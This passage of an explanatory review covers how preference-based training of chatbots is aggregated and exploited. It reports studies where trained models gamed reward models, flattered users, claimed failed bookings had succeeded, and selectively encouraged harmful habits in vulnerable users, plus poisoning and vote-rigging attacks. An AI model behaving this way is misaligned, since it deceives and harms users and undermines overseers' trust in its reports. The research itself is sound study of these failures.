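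The limits in the table still hold for Nash learning under this restriction. Its policy wins at least half its comparisons against every allowed opponent, including the policy with the highest average value. This means its own average value can be lower than that policy's only by a limited factor. The guarantee applies to the population as a whole, so some groups may still do badly.

### How a third colour reverses the choice

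Nash learning aims for the maximal lottery, the minimax strategy that Christiano proposed for circular preferences. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) compares this lottery with RLHF on a question about favourite colours. In the simulated population, 40% of people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other 60% rank them blue, red, green.

When only red and blue are available, blue wins three to two. When green is added, red has the highest Borda count, with 7 pairwise wins to blue's 6 and green's 2, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Green helps red because everyone prefers red to green, while two people prefer green to blue.

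The researchers trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from this population. RLHF produced a model that almost always answered blue when there were two colours and red when there were three. A method that approximates the maximal lottery produced blue in both cases.

The rankings alone don't show that red is a bad answer, although Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard the switch as a failure. Suppose the two people who put red first value it at 1 and blue at 0. If the other three value blue at 1 and red at 0.9, red is worth 0.94 on average and blue only 0.60. If those three value red at 0.1 instead, its average falls to 0.46, below blue's. Both sets of values fit the same rankings, so an argument for blue based on the rankings alone needs a reason other than average value.

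That case is reasonable. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that an answer that beats every other in a head-to-head vote best represents what a group wants. A majority vote also avoids comparing the strength of people's preferences, which is hard to measure and easy to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues worry about the neglect of low-income students, but they also say that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

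Following the majority is easiest to defend when the minority loses little, as with the tone of a letter. It is a poor way to decide whether a college adviser should mention grants. With only two options, the maximal lottery that Nash learning aims for also follows the majority, so replacing RLHF with Nash learning wouldn't help the low-income students.

### Learning more than one reward

A chatbot can give different people different answers. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) learns a separate reward for each person by treating individual tastes as mixtures of a few typical ones. These are called prototypes, although they are patterns the software learns, not examples that anyone sees.

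In one version, each answer and each person's ideal answer are points in a space of features. The model predicts that people prefer the answer closer to their ideal. Suppose one typical taste is for very short letters, at 0 on a scale of length, and another is for very long ones, at 1. Someone whose taste is three-quarters the first and one-quarter the second has an ideal of 0.25, so they would probably prefer a letter at 0.2 to one at 0.8. The system learns the typical tastes from everybody's data, so for a new person it only has to learn their mixture of those tastes.

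Chen and colleagues tested the approach on summaries of online posts, using a version that represents tastes differently. It predicted 92.8% of choices by people in the training data and, given ten of their comparisons, 91.6% of choices by new people. An earlier personalised method predicted 91.1% for people in the training data but only about 55% for new people. But the preferences were artificial, with a majority that always preferred longer summaries and a minority that preferred shorter ones, and real tastes are unlikely to divide so neatly.

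On a dataset of people's choices between AI-generated images, the system scored 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for a much larger reward model. A version with a single typical taste also beat the larger model, so personalisation doesn't explain the result. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict annotation guidelines made the recorded preferences too uniform. A developer who tells annotators exactly what to value will learn little about how they differ. The system can't represent a person whose taste lies outside the range of the typical tastes.

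Siththaranjan and colleagues keep one reward model but have it predict a range of values for each answer. In the simplest version, each answer has an average value and a spread:

P(A preferred to B) = N((average of A − average of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

N is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. The developer can treat a wide spread as a warning that people may disagree about an answer, or that the instructions they followed may conflict.

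They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The test prompts were jailbreaks, requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. The best version of the new model did so for 13% when the researchers scored each answer by the low end of its predicted range. It was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness, at 66% instead of 68%. Without this cautious scoring, the new models did worse than the ordinary one.

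The range doesn't determine how to resolve a conflict. Scoring by the low end makes sense when one group of annotators thinks an answer is dangerous, but it is a bad way to choose jokes because it would reject a joke that most people love and a few dislike.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) combines personalisation with Nash learning. Chatbots often have some information about a user from settings and earlier conversations, so they can give different answers to different groups. But one person may belong to several groups, such as students, parents and people on low incomes, and receives only one answer. Training separately on every combination of groups would leave very little data for each combination.

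Their method trains one policy that meets the best possible distortion limit for all the groups at once, given enough comparisons. The number of comparisons it needs rises slowly with the number of groups, but the total must be larger when some groups are small. In a test based on people's real ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. A distortion of 1.28 means that the best single policy for that group would have given it 28% more value.

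The coffee result also shows that losses can be modest when nobody has designed the population to make them large. The benefit of groups depends on how alike their members are. The method can come close to giving a group's members the most value possible if nearly all of them have the same favourite answer, but the original worst-case limit still applies if membership reveals nothing about what people want.

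## How do systems in training exploit each format?

A system in training can exploit errors in the reward model or in people's judgement to earn a higher reward without giving better answers. For example, if annotators like letters that cite invented laws, a more accurate reward model doesn't help. Most measurements of reward model errors come from comparisons. The evidence on ratings comes largely from AI judges and simulated users, and there is very little on larger choice sets.

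### The reward rises while the answers get worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimized too far against an imperfect reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human annotators and treated its scores as the true reward. They labelled the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as preferred, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

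They then optimised against the smaller models, either with reinforcement learning or with best-of-n sampling, in which a policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In both cases the smaller model's score kept rising, while the true reward rose, peaked and fell. The researchers measured optimisation pressure by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the starting policy and the new one. For best-of-n sampling, this is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true reward followed these curves:

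best-of-n: true reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a measures how quickly quality improves at first, and b measures how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. Picking the best of 150 answers gives a d of about 2 and a true reward of 1, which is the peak. Picking the best of 22,000, nearly 150 times as many, gives a d of about 3 and a true reward of only 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then held for up to 60,000.

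Random error in the scores explains part of the shortfall, because the answer with the highest score is often one that the reward model happened to overrate. But under simple assumptions about the errors, this only slows the improvement. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to longer answers, and the policy will keep adding paragraphs after they have stopped helping. In other experiments with InstructGPT, the researchers saw optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

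Reward models that were larger or trained on more data reached higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Adding the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not increase true reward at any given distance from that policy. The penalty worked like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

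### How much pressure the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

largest possible gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the maximum divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows. The reasoning treats training as a search for the best of many random answers. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of N answers beats the average by roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, so no training method can do better than finding the best of those 2M. Limiting divergence to K has a similar effect, because the policy can then select about as strictly as someone choosing the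 best of exp(K) answers.

Once the optimization pressure K exceeds roughly log M, where M is the number of comparisons, more pressure can only exploit errors. Doubling the number of comparisons raises log M by 0.69, whether the developer starts with 1,000 or 100,000. With best-of-n sampling, that increase justifies choosing from about twice as many answers.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues treated the judgments of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as correct and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, the trained models chose from up to 8,192 answers. With error-free labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, while a straight line in M explained only about half. For the smallest model, plain log M did almost as well. The pattern held when random errors reversed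 about a third of the labels.

Collecting more comparisons therefore brings very small returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by about 40%. The test used no human labels, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. Aouad and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the same rise and fall in methods like direct preference optimisation, so removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem.

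Both experiments used only comparisons, so they don't show whether a reward model trained on ratings would fail earlier or later than one trained on comparisons. They also leave out annotators' mistakes, since the large reward model was right by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

### More convincing, but not more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for the effect on real people. In one task, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks have known right answers, so the study could compare what people approved with what was correct.

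For question answering, the researchers trained the model against two different reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users put a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people check code. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

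Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. The table shows how often people approved an output that was wrong.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and quoted more plausible evidence, some of it invented. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the judges wrote. The judges spent at least as much time on the trained model's outputs as on the original's, so they weren't simply trying less hard.

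These figures now deserve much less weight. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found major bugs, including some that cut off part of the model's input. A model without the information it needs can't learn to answer correctly, so it can earn reward only by being persuasive. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments, the one with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer language model and a more realistic set-up, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they also fixed the bugs, the result reversed, and training appeared to make the answers much more accurate. They didn't rerun the programming experiment, but they report that the code had cut short about 35% of its prompts.

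The challengers do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their correction suggests that the incentive matters most when a system cannot find the right answer, either because the task is beyond its ability or because information is missing. A convincing wrong answer is then its best way to earn approval. If the system can earn approval by finding the right answer, training may teach it to do that instead.

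### Assertive, long and flattering answers

A system can win approval by simple means. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. They also describe a model that was rewarded using votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and learned to write longer, lower-quality answers.

These features are attractive targets because a policy controls them completely and can produce them easily. Changing "the boiler may need a new part" to "the boiler needs a new part" takes no knowledge of boilers. Strong optimisation can then turn annotators' slight preference for an assertive tone into a habit of the policy, as it did with the invented laws.

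It is hard to say how much of a chatbot's flattery comes from training on preferences. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier studies found some evidence that RLHF contributes, but that models may also learn to flatter from the text used in initial training.

### Do scores resist style better than comparisons?

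Tripathi and colleagues tested whether the format changes how easily style sways a judge. Their judges were four language models from the Llama and Qwen families, two with 3 billion parameters and two with more than 70 billion. The judges first picked the better of two existing answers to questions from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. Another model then rewrote each losing answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts or correct mistakes. The researchers counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer. They repeated the test with scores from 1 to 7.

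| How the losing answer changed | Comparisons that flipped | Verdicts from scores that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordier and more complex | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

In another test, the judges had to assess only whether answers followed formatting instructions, such as using exactly three paragraphs. A program could check this, so the researchers knew which answers were equally good. The judges gave equally good answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared answers instead, they could call a tie but did so in only 2% to 7% of cases, and they tended to favour the answer with the irrelevant feature.

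The two largest judges also evaluated pairs in which one answer followed all three instructions and the other broke some of them. Without a change of style, the judges usually identified the better answer in both formats. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while scores stayed about as accurate. When the answers of the three lowest-ranked models were rewritten to be more assertive, those models climbed sharply on a leaderboard built from comparisons and moved less on one built from scores.

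A low flip rate can mean that the judge is insensitive to differences in quality. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never flip, but it would be useless. The researchers calculated each score as an average over the seven possible grades, weighted by the judge's probability of giving each one. These averages would almost never match exactly, so the high rate of ties probably depends on rounding. The test with broken instructions is the best evidence against insensitivity, because the scores did separate good answers from bad in that test. But a broken formatting rule is easy to detect, and scores may miss subtler differences in quality that a comparison would catch.

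Coarse scores may also protect a single verdict better than they protect a trained system. Suppose nine annotators in ten give two versions of a letter the same score, and the tenth gives the more assertive version one point more. Few verdicts change, but a reward model trained by regression learns the average, which is 0.1 points higher for the assertive version. Strong optimisation will still push a policy towards the assertive tone.

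The three features produced nearly identical flip rates, so the rewriting itself may have caused some of the flips. The rewriting model may have made every answer clearer, whatever the intended style. People may also react differently from these judges. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* identified the better answer more often by comparison than by rubric score, although much of that advantage may have come from length. The safest conclusion is that comparisons magnify the most visible difference between answers, which helps when that difference is quality and hurts when it is style.

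### Judges that change their minds

AI judges also give inconsistent verdicts on the same pair of answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two OpenAI models compared the same pair 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. The rate was above 20% on 28% of the tasks and reached 56% on one. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and the two judges agreed on only 76% of tasks.

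Scores were also noisy: the margin of error for one score was about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale, much larger than the typical gap between the two answers. The study had a single author and used only one company's models. It also deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so these rates are probably higher than a developer would see on ordinary data.

Random changes of this kind don't explain the flips Tripathi and colleagues found, because they used the judge's underlying probabilities and averaged over both orders of the answers. A policy also can't exploit pure noise, because no style of writing makes a random verdict more likely to favour it. But unstable verdicts show where a judge has little basis for choosing, and in those cases a small bias towards a certain tone or length can decide the outcome. Majority voting removes the noise but not this bias. On average, a majority vote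 needed 11 repeats to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time.

### The case against thumbs

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it because the model flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. According to the company, the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

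Thumbs data may be especially prone to rewarding flattery. A user who hears that a bad plan is brilliant may press thumbs up at once and regret it a month later. Users also had no second answer on the screen to show that the praise was excessive. But OpenAI made several changes at the same time, including to the model's memory, and thought each had looked beneficial on its own, so its account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from thumbs data.

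The same feedback also made the problem harder to catch. Before a release, OpenAI gives a new model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they use it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly "off", but according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the positive results from users persuaded the company to release it. Because these tests included comparisons as well as ratings, the episode is better evidence against relying on users' immediate reactions than against ratings as a format.

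Williams and colleagues studied a more extreme version of this problem in simulation. They used KTO, the method that learns from single thumbs, to train Llama 3 8B over several rounds of conversations. Other language models played the users and supplied the thumbs. The conversations covered four situations:

- **Therapy:** Users wanted support for a harmful habit and approved of encouragement. The model learned to give it.
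- **Booking:** A booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice:** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and if they did, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics:** Users revealed their opinions in their questions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

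These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the model had been through safety training and gave mostly harmless answers at first. The researchers saw similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy conversations, another experiment made only 2% of users easy to win over with encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging every user would have lost approval from the other 98%, which the model avoided by targeting only the vulnerable ones. Averaging test results over many users would hide this behaviour, and standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

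No real users took part, and the simulated users in the advice conversations were unrealistic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. They attribute the problems to imperfect feedback rather than to thumbs ratings or KTO, and expect similar problems with paid annotators. User feedback is riskier, though, because a chatbot has the user's messages when it answers and can adapt to that person's weaknesses. It usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. This added risk comes from who gives the feedback, so a chatbot could target vulnerable users just as well if they compared two answers instead of giving a thumbs up or down.

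### When the system writes the alternatives

A system can also exploit choices from a set if it writes every option. Suppose a chatbot recommends one draft to the tenant, shows two alternatives beside it, and earns a reward whenever the tenant picks its recommendation. If all three drafts have a true reward of 2, the Luce choice rule predicts that the tenant will pick the recommended one 33% of the time. If the chatbot replaces the two alternatives with drafts that have a true reward of 0, the prediction rises to 79%. The recommended draft is no better, and the tenant has lost two good alternatives. In people, the attraction effect could increase the gain.

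The trick works if the system is rewarded for the pick itself. A reward model fitted to full records of the choice sets would not raise a draft's score just because it won more often against weak rivals. Adding a "none of these" option and rewarding a pick of any draft also removes the advantage. If "none" is worth 1, the tenant will choose a draft 89% of the time when all three are good, and 78% when two are weak.

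No experiment so far appears to have shown a trained system learning to offer weak alternatives. The closest evidence comes from Tripathi and colleagues, who had two Llama 3 models act as judges and rank three answers, then replaced one of the three. The order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and on where the replacement appeared. The contents of a set can therefore change how a judge ranks two answers, which is a condition for exploiting the set through more than the simple arithmetic of the Luce rule. But the replacements were ordinary answers, not ones designed to favor either of the other two.

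### Picking a winner from private versions

Developers can optimise for comparisons without further training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a company could test several versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the one that users liked best. This is best-of-n sampling with whole models in place of answers. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. If the scores follow the Elo scale used in chess, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes.

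The best of 20 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points requires a standard deviation of only about 27 points among the versions' measured scores. If the versions are equally good, the whole gain is luck, and a fresh round of votes on the winner would remove it. If they really differ, fresh votes will confirm the gain, but the winner is only the version best at attracting votes. A company that tests one version with longer, more confident answers may select that style without having trained for it.

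The effect can also spread beyond the leaderboard because developers, including Wen and colleagues, train reward models on Arena votes. A company that tests privately has an advantage over one that submits a single model, even if neither has tried to deceive anyone.

### What the defences achieve

The evidence is clearest for defences against errors in the reward model. More comparisons and larger reward models both raise the peak, though the benefit of adding comparisons shrinks quickly. A developer can also stop training before the peak, but finding it requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which the reward model was meant to replace.

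Collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changes should help more. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate by how much. If the developer splits training into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the true reward increases by:

gain from fresh labels = b × d × log k

Every doubling of the number of rounds then adds the same amount, 0.69 × b × d. The gain grows with b, which is large when the reward model's errors do the most damage. This result is derived rather than measured. It assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the rounds become very short. A Pong player from 2017 is direct evidence that old labels can leave a serious gap. Its designers collected all their comparisons at the start, and it never tried to score.

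Asking judges to ignore style has little effect. Tripathi and colleagues' instructions told the judges to be objective, to disregard length and to consider only the formatting rules, yet comparisons still favoured wordier and more assertive answers. A developer can instead correct for length when fitting the reward model:

P(A preferred to B) = S(r(A) − r(B) + c × (length of A − length of B))

S is the logistic function, and the fitted value of c measures how much length alone sways people. The developer keeps c while learning from the comparisons and drops it when training the policy, so the policy gets no reward for length itself. But a letter may be longer because it includes the date on which the heating failed, and the correction can discount some of that useful detail as if it were padding. Tripathi and colleagues cite several methods that correct for length but don't test them. In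 their own experiments, asking for scores instead of comparisons reduced flips from about 35% to 9%, though the reservations above about what the scores may have missed still apply.

Better-informed judges would address the human errors directly. Wen and colleagues' readers had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens, which normally take around 15 minutes to read, so they had little chance of catching a quotation taken out of context. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead of approval, the model gave more correct answers and its wrong ones misled people far less often. The size of this improvement is uncertain because it comes from the same project whose code Chandna and colleagues criticise. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately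 trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing.

Delayed judgements make sense when a problem only becomes apparent later. A traveller who rates the chatbot after arriving at the airport will know whether the booking exists. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but this was a stated intention rather than a measured effect. Delay can also fail. In Williams and colleagues' advice conversations, the later ratings contributed to the problem because users who had followed the harmful advice felt good about it for the rest of the conversation.

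The same simulations tested two defences against gaming thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Mixing in public safety data improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training worked better, though none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, and the filter often let those conversations through.

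## Can the people who give feedback game it?

People can distort preference signals by giving answers they don't believe or haven't thought about. An annotator who wants a chatbot to share their politics may exaggerate their preferences. An outsider may want to raise a model's leaderboard rank or get a chatbot to repeat a false claim. A paid worker who wants to finish sooner may guess or hand the task to a language model. Limiting each person's influence helps against a few determined manipulators, but not when many workers guess.

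### How far can one person move the result?

Suppose five annotators honestly score a message 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6 out of 10, which gives a mean of 5.2. One of the annotators who gave a 6 wants the final score to be 6. If the final score is the mean, this annotator can raise it to exactly 6 by reporting 10 instead. If it is the median, or middle score, it stays at 5 whatever this annotator reports, because the other four scores are 4, 5, 5 and 6.

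If people want the final score to be close to their own, lying never helps them when that score is the median rating. Someone whose honest rating is above the median can't change it by rating higher, and can only push it further away by rating below it. But strong opinions don't move the median any more than mild ones do, even when they are sincere. If three annotators give a letter a 6 and two give it a 1 because they noticed an invented law, the mean is 4 but the median is 6.

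Comparisons leave less room for exaggeration, since each one adds a single win however strongly the annotator claims to feel. But one person can still skew the result by answering many of them. Suppose 80 comparisons from other people split evenly between A and B, and one person adds 20 that all favour A. A now wins 60% of the time, so its reward rises above B's. Limiting the number of judgements per person would prevent this.

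People can also lie selectively. Suppose that, from best to worst, three annotators rank the landlord drafts firm, friendly, detailed, and two rank them friendly, firm, detailed. Each annotator compares all three pairs, but the two who like the friendly draft best pretend to prefer the detailed draft to the firm one.

| Draft | Wins with honest answers | Wins after two lies |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 8 | 6 |
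| Friendly | 7 | 7 |
| Detailed | 0 | 2 |

Two lies in 15 comparisons, neither of them about the friendly draft, move that draft into first place. This works because the Bradley-Terry model ranks pooled comparisons by their Borda count. Rankings of larger sets make such lies more powerful. An annotator who moves the main rival from second place to last in a ranking of nine takes seven wins from it with one answer. A rule that picks the winner of head-to-head votes would still choose the firm draft here, though other lies can defeat that rule.

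### When honesty is the losing strategy

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who answer comparisons in whatever way gets them the policy they want. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can do better by lying, whatever the others do. In the paper's model, each labeller's true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the developer wants the policy with the highest average value.

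One of their examples fits the landlord's message. The chatbot can write Draft A, with 0.5 units of politeness and 0.5 of detail, or Draft B, with 0.75 of politeness and no detail. One labeller cares only about politeness and the other only about detail. If both are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so the developer's method chooses A. If the first labeller pretends to dislike detail as much as they like politeness, A seems to be worth nothing to them. Its apparent total falls to 0.5, below B's 0.75, so the method chooses B. The first labeller gains 0.25 by lying, and the other loses 0.5.

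When a developer uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit a separate reward to each person, labellers can exaggerate their preferences just by answering consistently, because more consistent answers imply stronger preferences under the model. They can do this even though they only answer comparisons and never state any weights.

In the worst case, a single liar can cause the group a loss arbitrarily close to the largest that the limits on rewards allow. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one labeller slightly prefers an answer that is worthless to everyone else. The answer also contains a lot of a feature that nobody cares about, including this labeller. By claiming to care intensely about the feature, the labeller gets the method to choose the answer. The liar must claim to care as much as all the others put together, so putting every labeller's reward on the same scale would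 block this example when there are many labellers.

The proof concerns one published method for combining diverse preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that another method, which is designed to maximise the value to the worst-off labeller, also rewards lying. These results show what labellers could achieve by lying, but there seems to be little direct evidence of how often they try.

### What it costs to make lying useless

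A result from voting theory limits what any remedy can do. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a voting rule is strategyproof, meaning no voter can ever gain by lying, and at least three options can win, then one voter always gets their favourite. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any such vote into a training problem by treating each candidate as a possible answer. A strategyproof training method would also be a strategyproof voting rule, so the same limit applies to it.

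Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite answer worth 1, and they all share a second choice worth 0.99. Each labeller places almost no value on any other answer. A method that obeys one labeller produces a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would produce 9.9. Picking the labeller at random doesn't help. In general, with k labellers, a strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average value, however many comparisons the developer collects.

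Kleine Buening and colleagues escape this result by adding an assumption about what the policy can do. Their method works as follows:

1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each labeller's comparisons.
2. Work out a range of weights that would be consistent with each labeller's answers.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers, allowing for those ranges.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians.

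The assumption is that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others, anywhere between fixed limits. The best policy is then as polite as possible if the median weight on politeness is positive, and as impolite as possible if it is negative. This makes the problem a separate yes-or-no vote on each feature. Majority voting between two options gives nobody a reason to lie, and the impossibility result applies only to three or more options.

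In the example with Drafts A and B, the assumption fails because more politeness means less detail. It will often fail for real answers too, since an answer can't be both as detailed and as short as possible. The guarantee is therefore most relevant to features that a chatbot can adjust separately.

Even when the assumption holds, uncertainty about the weights leaves a small incentive to lie. Ignoring logarithms, the limit on what a labeller can gain is:

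limit on gain from lying ∝ κ × √(d / n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeller, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each labeller halves the limit. The labellers can't change κ, because the developer picks the pairs.

The policy's shortfall from the best possible average value has two parts. One is proportional to √(d / k) and arises because the median taste differs from the average taste. It shrinks as the developer adds labellers, provided tastes are spread evenly around the average. Otherwise, the median can reflect a majority's weak preference however many people take part, as in the Pell Grants example.

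The other part is proportional to k × √(d / n). To keep it constant while doubling the number of labellers, a developer would need four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. The guarantee includes this extra factor of k even if all the labellers are honest and want the same thing.

### Learning from other people's answers

Developers who choose each question based on earlier answers may reveal something about those answers to annotators. If the questions keep returning to the same two drafts, an annotator can guess that these are the leading candidates. Conitzer and Sandholm point out in *Vote Elicitation* that this may give people who answer later an unfair advantage and make voters less truthful. Developers can avoid this by restricting how they choose questions, but then they have to ask more of them.

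*Lie on the Fly* (Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2019) tested how much lying matters under the Borda rule, using simulated voters with preferences from four real datasets. The voters knew which options could still win, but had to keep each lie consistent with their earlier answers because the software could detect contradictions. Manipulation was possible in only a small share of cases and had little effect on the outcome. Avoiding the riskiest questions reduced manipulation further but made the process longer.

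The consistency check wouldn't work as well for chatbot answers. Honest annotators often contradict themselves when they judge the same pair again, so a strict rule would exclude many of them.

### Dishonest votes on leaderboards

A high rank on Chatbot Arena brings publicity and customers, which gives companies and their supporters a reason to cheat. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated dishonest voting on an offline copy of the site. The top five models had between 14,500 and 77,500 votes each, and moving one of them by one place took between about 160 and 3,100 dishonest votes. Low-ranked models had fewer votes and were easier to move. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran similar simulations in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* and improved models' ranks with only hundreds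 of votes.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested how strategic votes change rankings, using about 100,000 public votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, and 23 models could rise by more than ten. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes. The researchers attribute this weakness to the Borda count, which lets votes about a model's rivals affect its rank, as in the example with the three drafts. Adding copies of existing models could also raise a model by up to 15 places, so near-duplicates can distort leaderboards as well as rewards.

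All these figures come from simulations, and Chatbot Arena told Huang, Nasr and colleagues that it knew of no real attempts. When the leading models are nearly tied, a few dishonest votes can change which one ranks first without much changing their estimated quality. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes could change which model came first, even if every vote was honest. Rankings from MT-Bench, which used expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were more stable.

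The platform's defences include bot detection, limits on how often people can vote and checks for suspicious users. At the time of the study, the platform was also adding logins and tests to tell people from software. Huang, Nasr and colleagues say these measures make manipulation much more expensive but can't prevent it, because someone with enough money could hire many people to vote.

They also tested a statistical check that compares a user's votes with those of ordinary users. It caught careless manipulators but not those who used the published ranking to make their other votes look normal. Publishing slightly altered scores made these manipulators easier to detect but made the leaderboard less accurate. This conflicts with another safeguard, openness. LMArena (2025), as the platform later called itself, publishes its ranking code and some of its data so that outsiders can check the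 results.

### Teaching a chatbot false claims

Users who rate a chatbot's answers may be able to change what it tells everyone else. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) tested this on open models with 7 billion parameters. The simulated attacker could only write prompts and rate the answers, like any other user. In the main experiments, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 ratings used for training.

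When the model had to choose between a true statement and a false one about an invented animal, it chose the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% to 65% afterwards. Its scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. In a test with false financial news, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate of false choices from 34% to 73%. Adding honest feedback therefore gave little protection, and the number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share.

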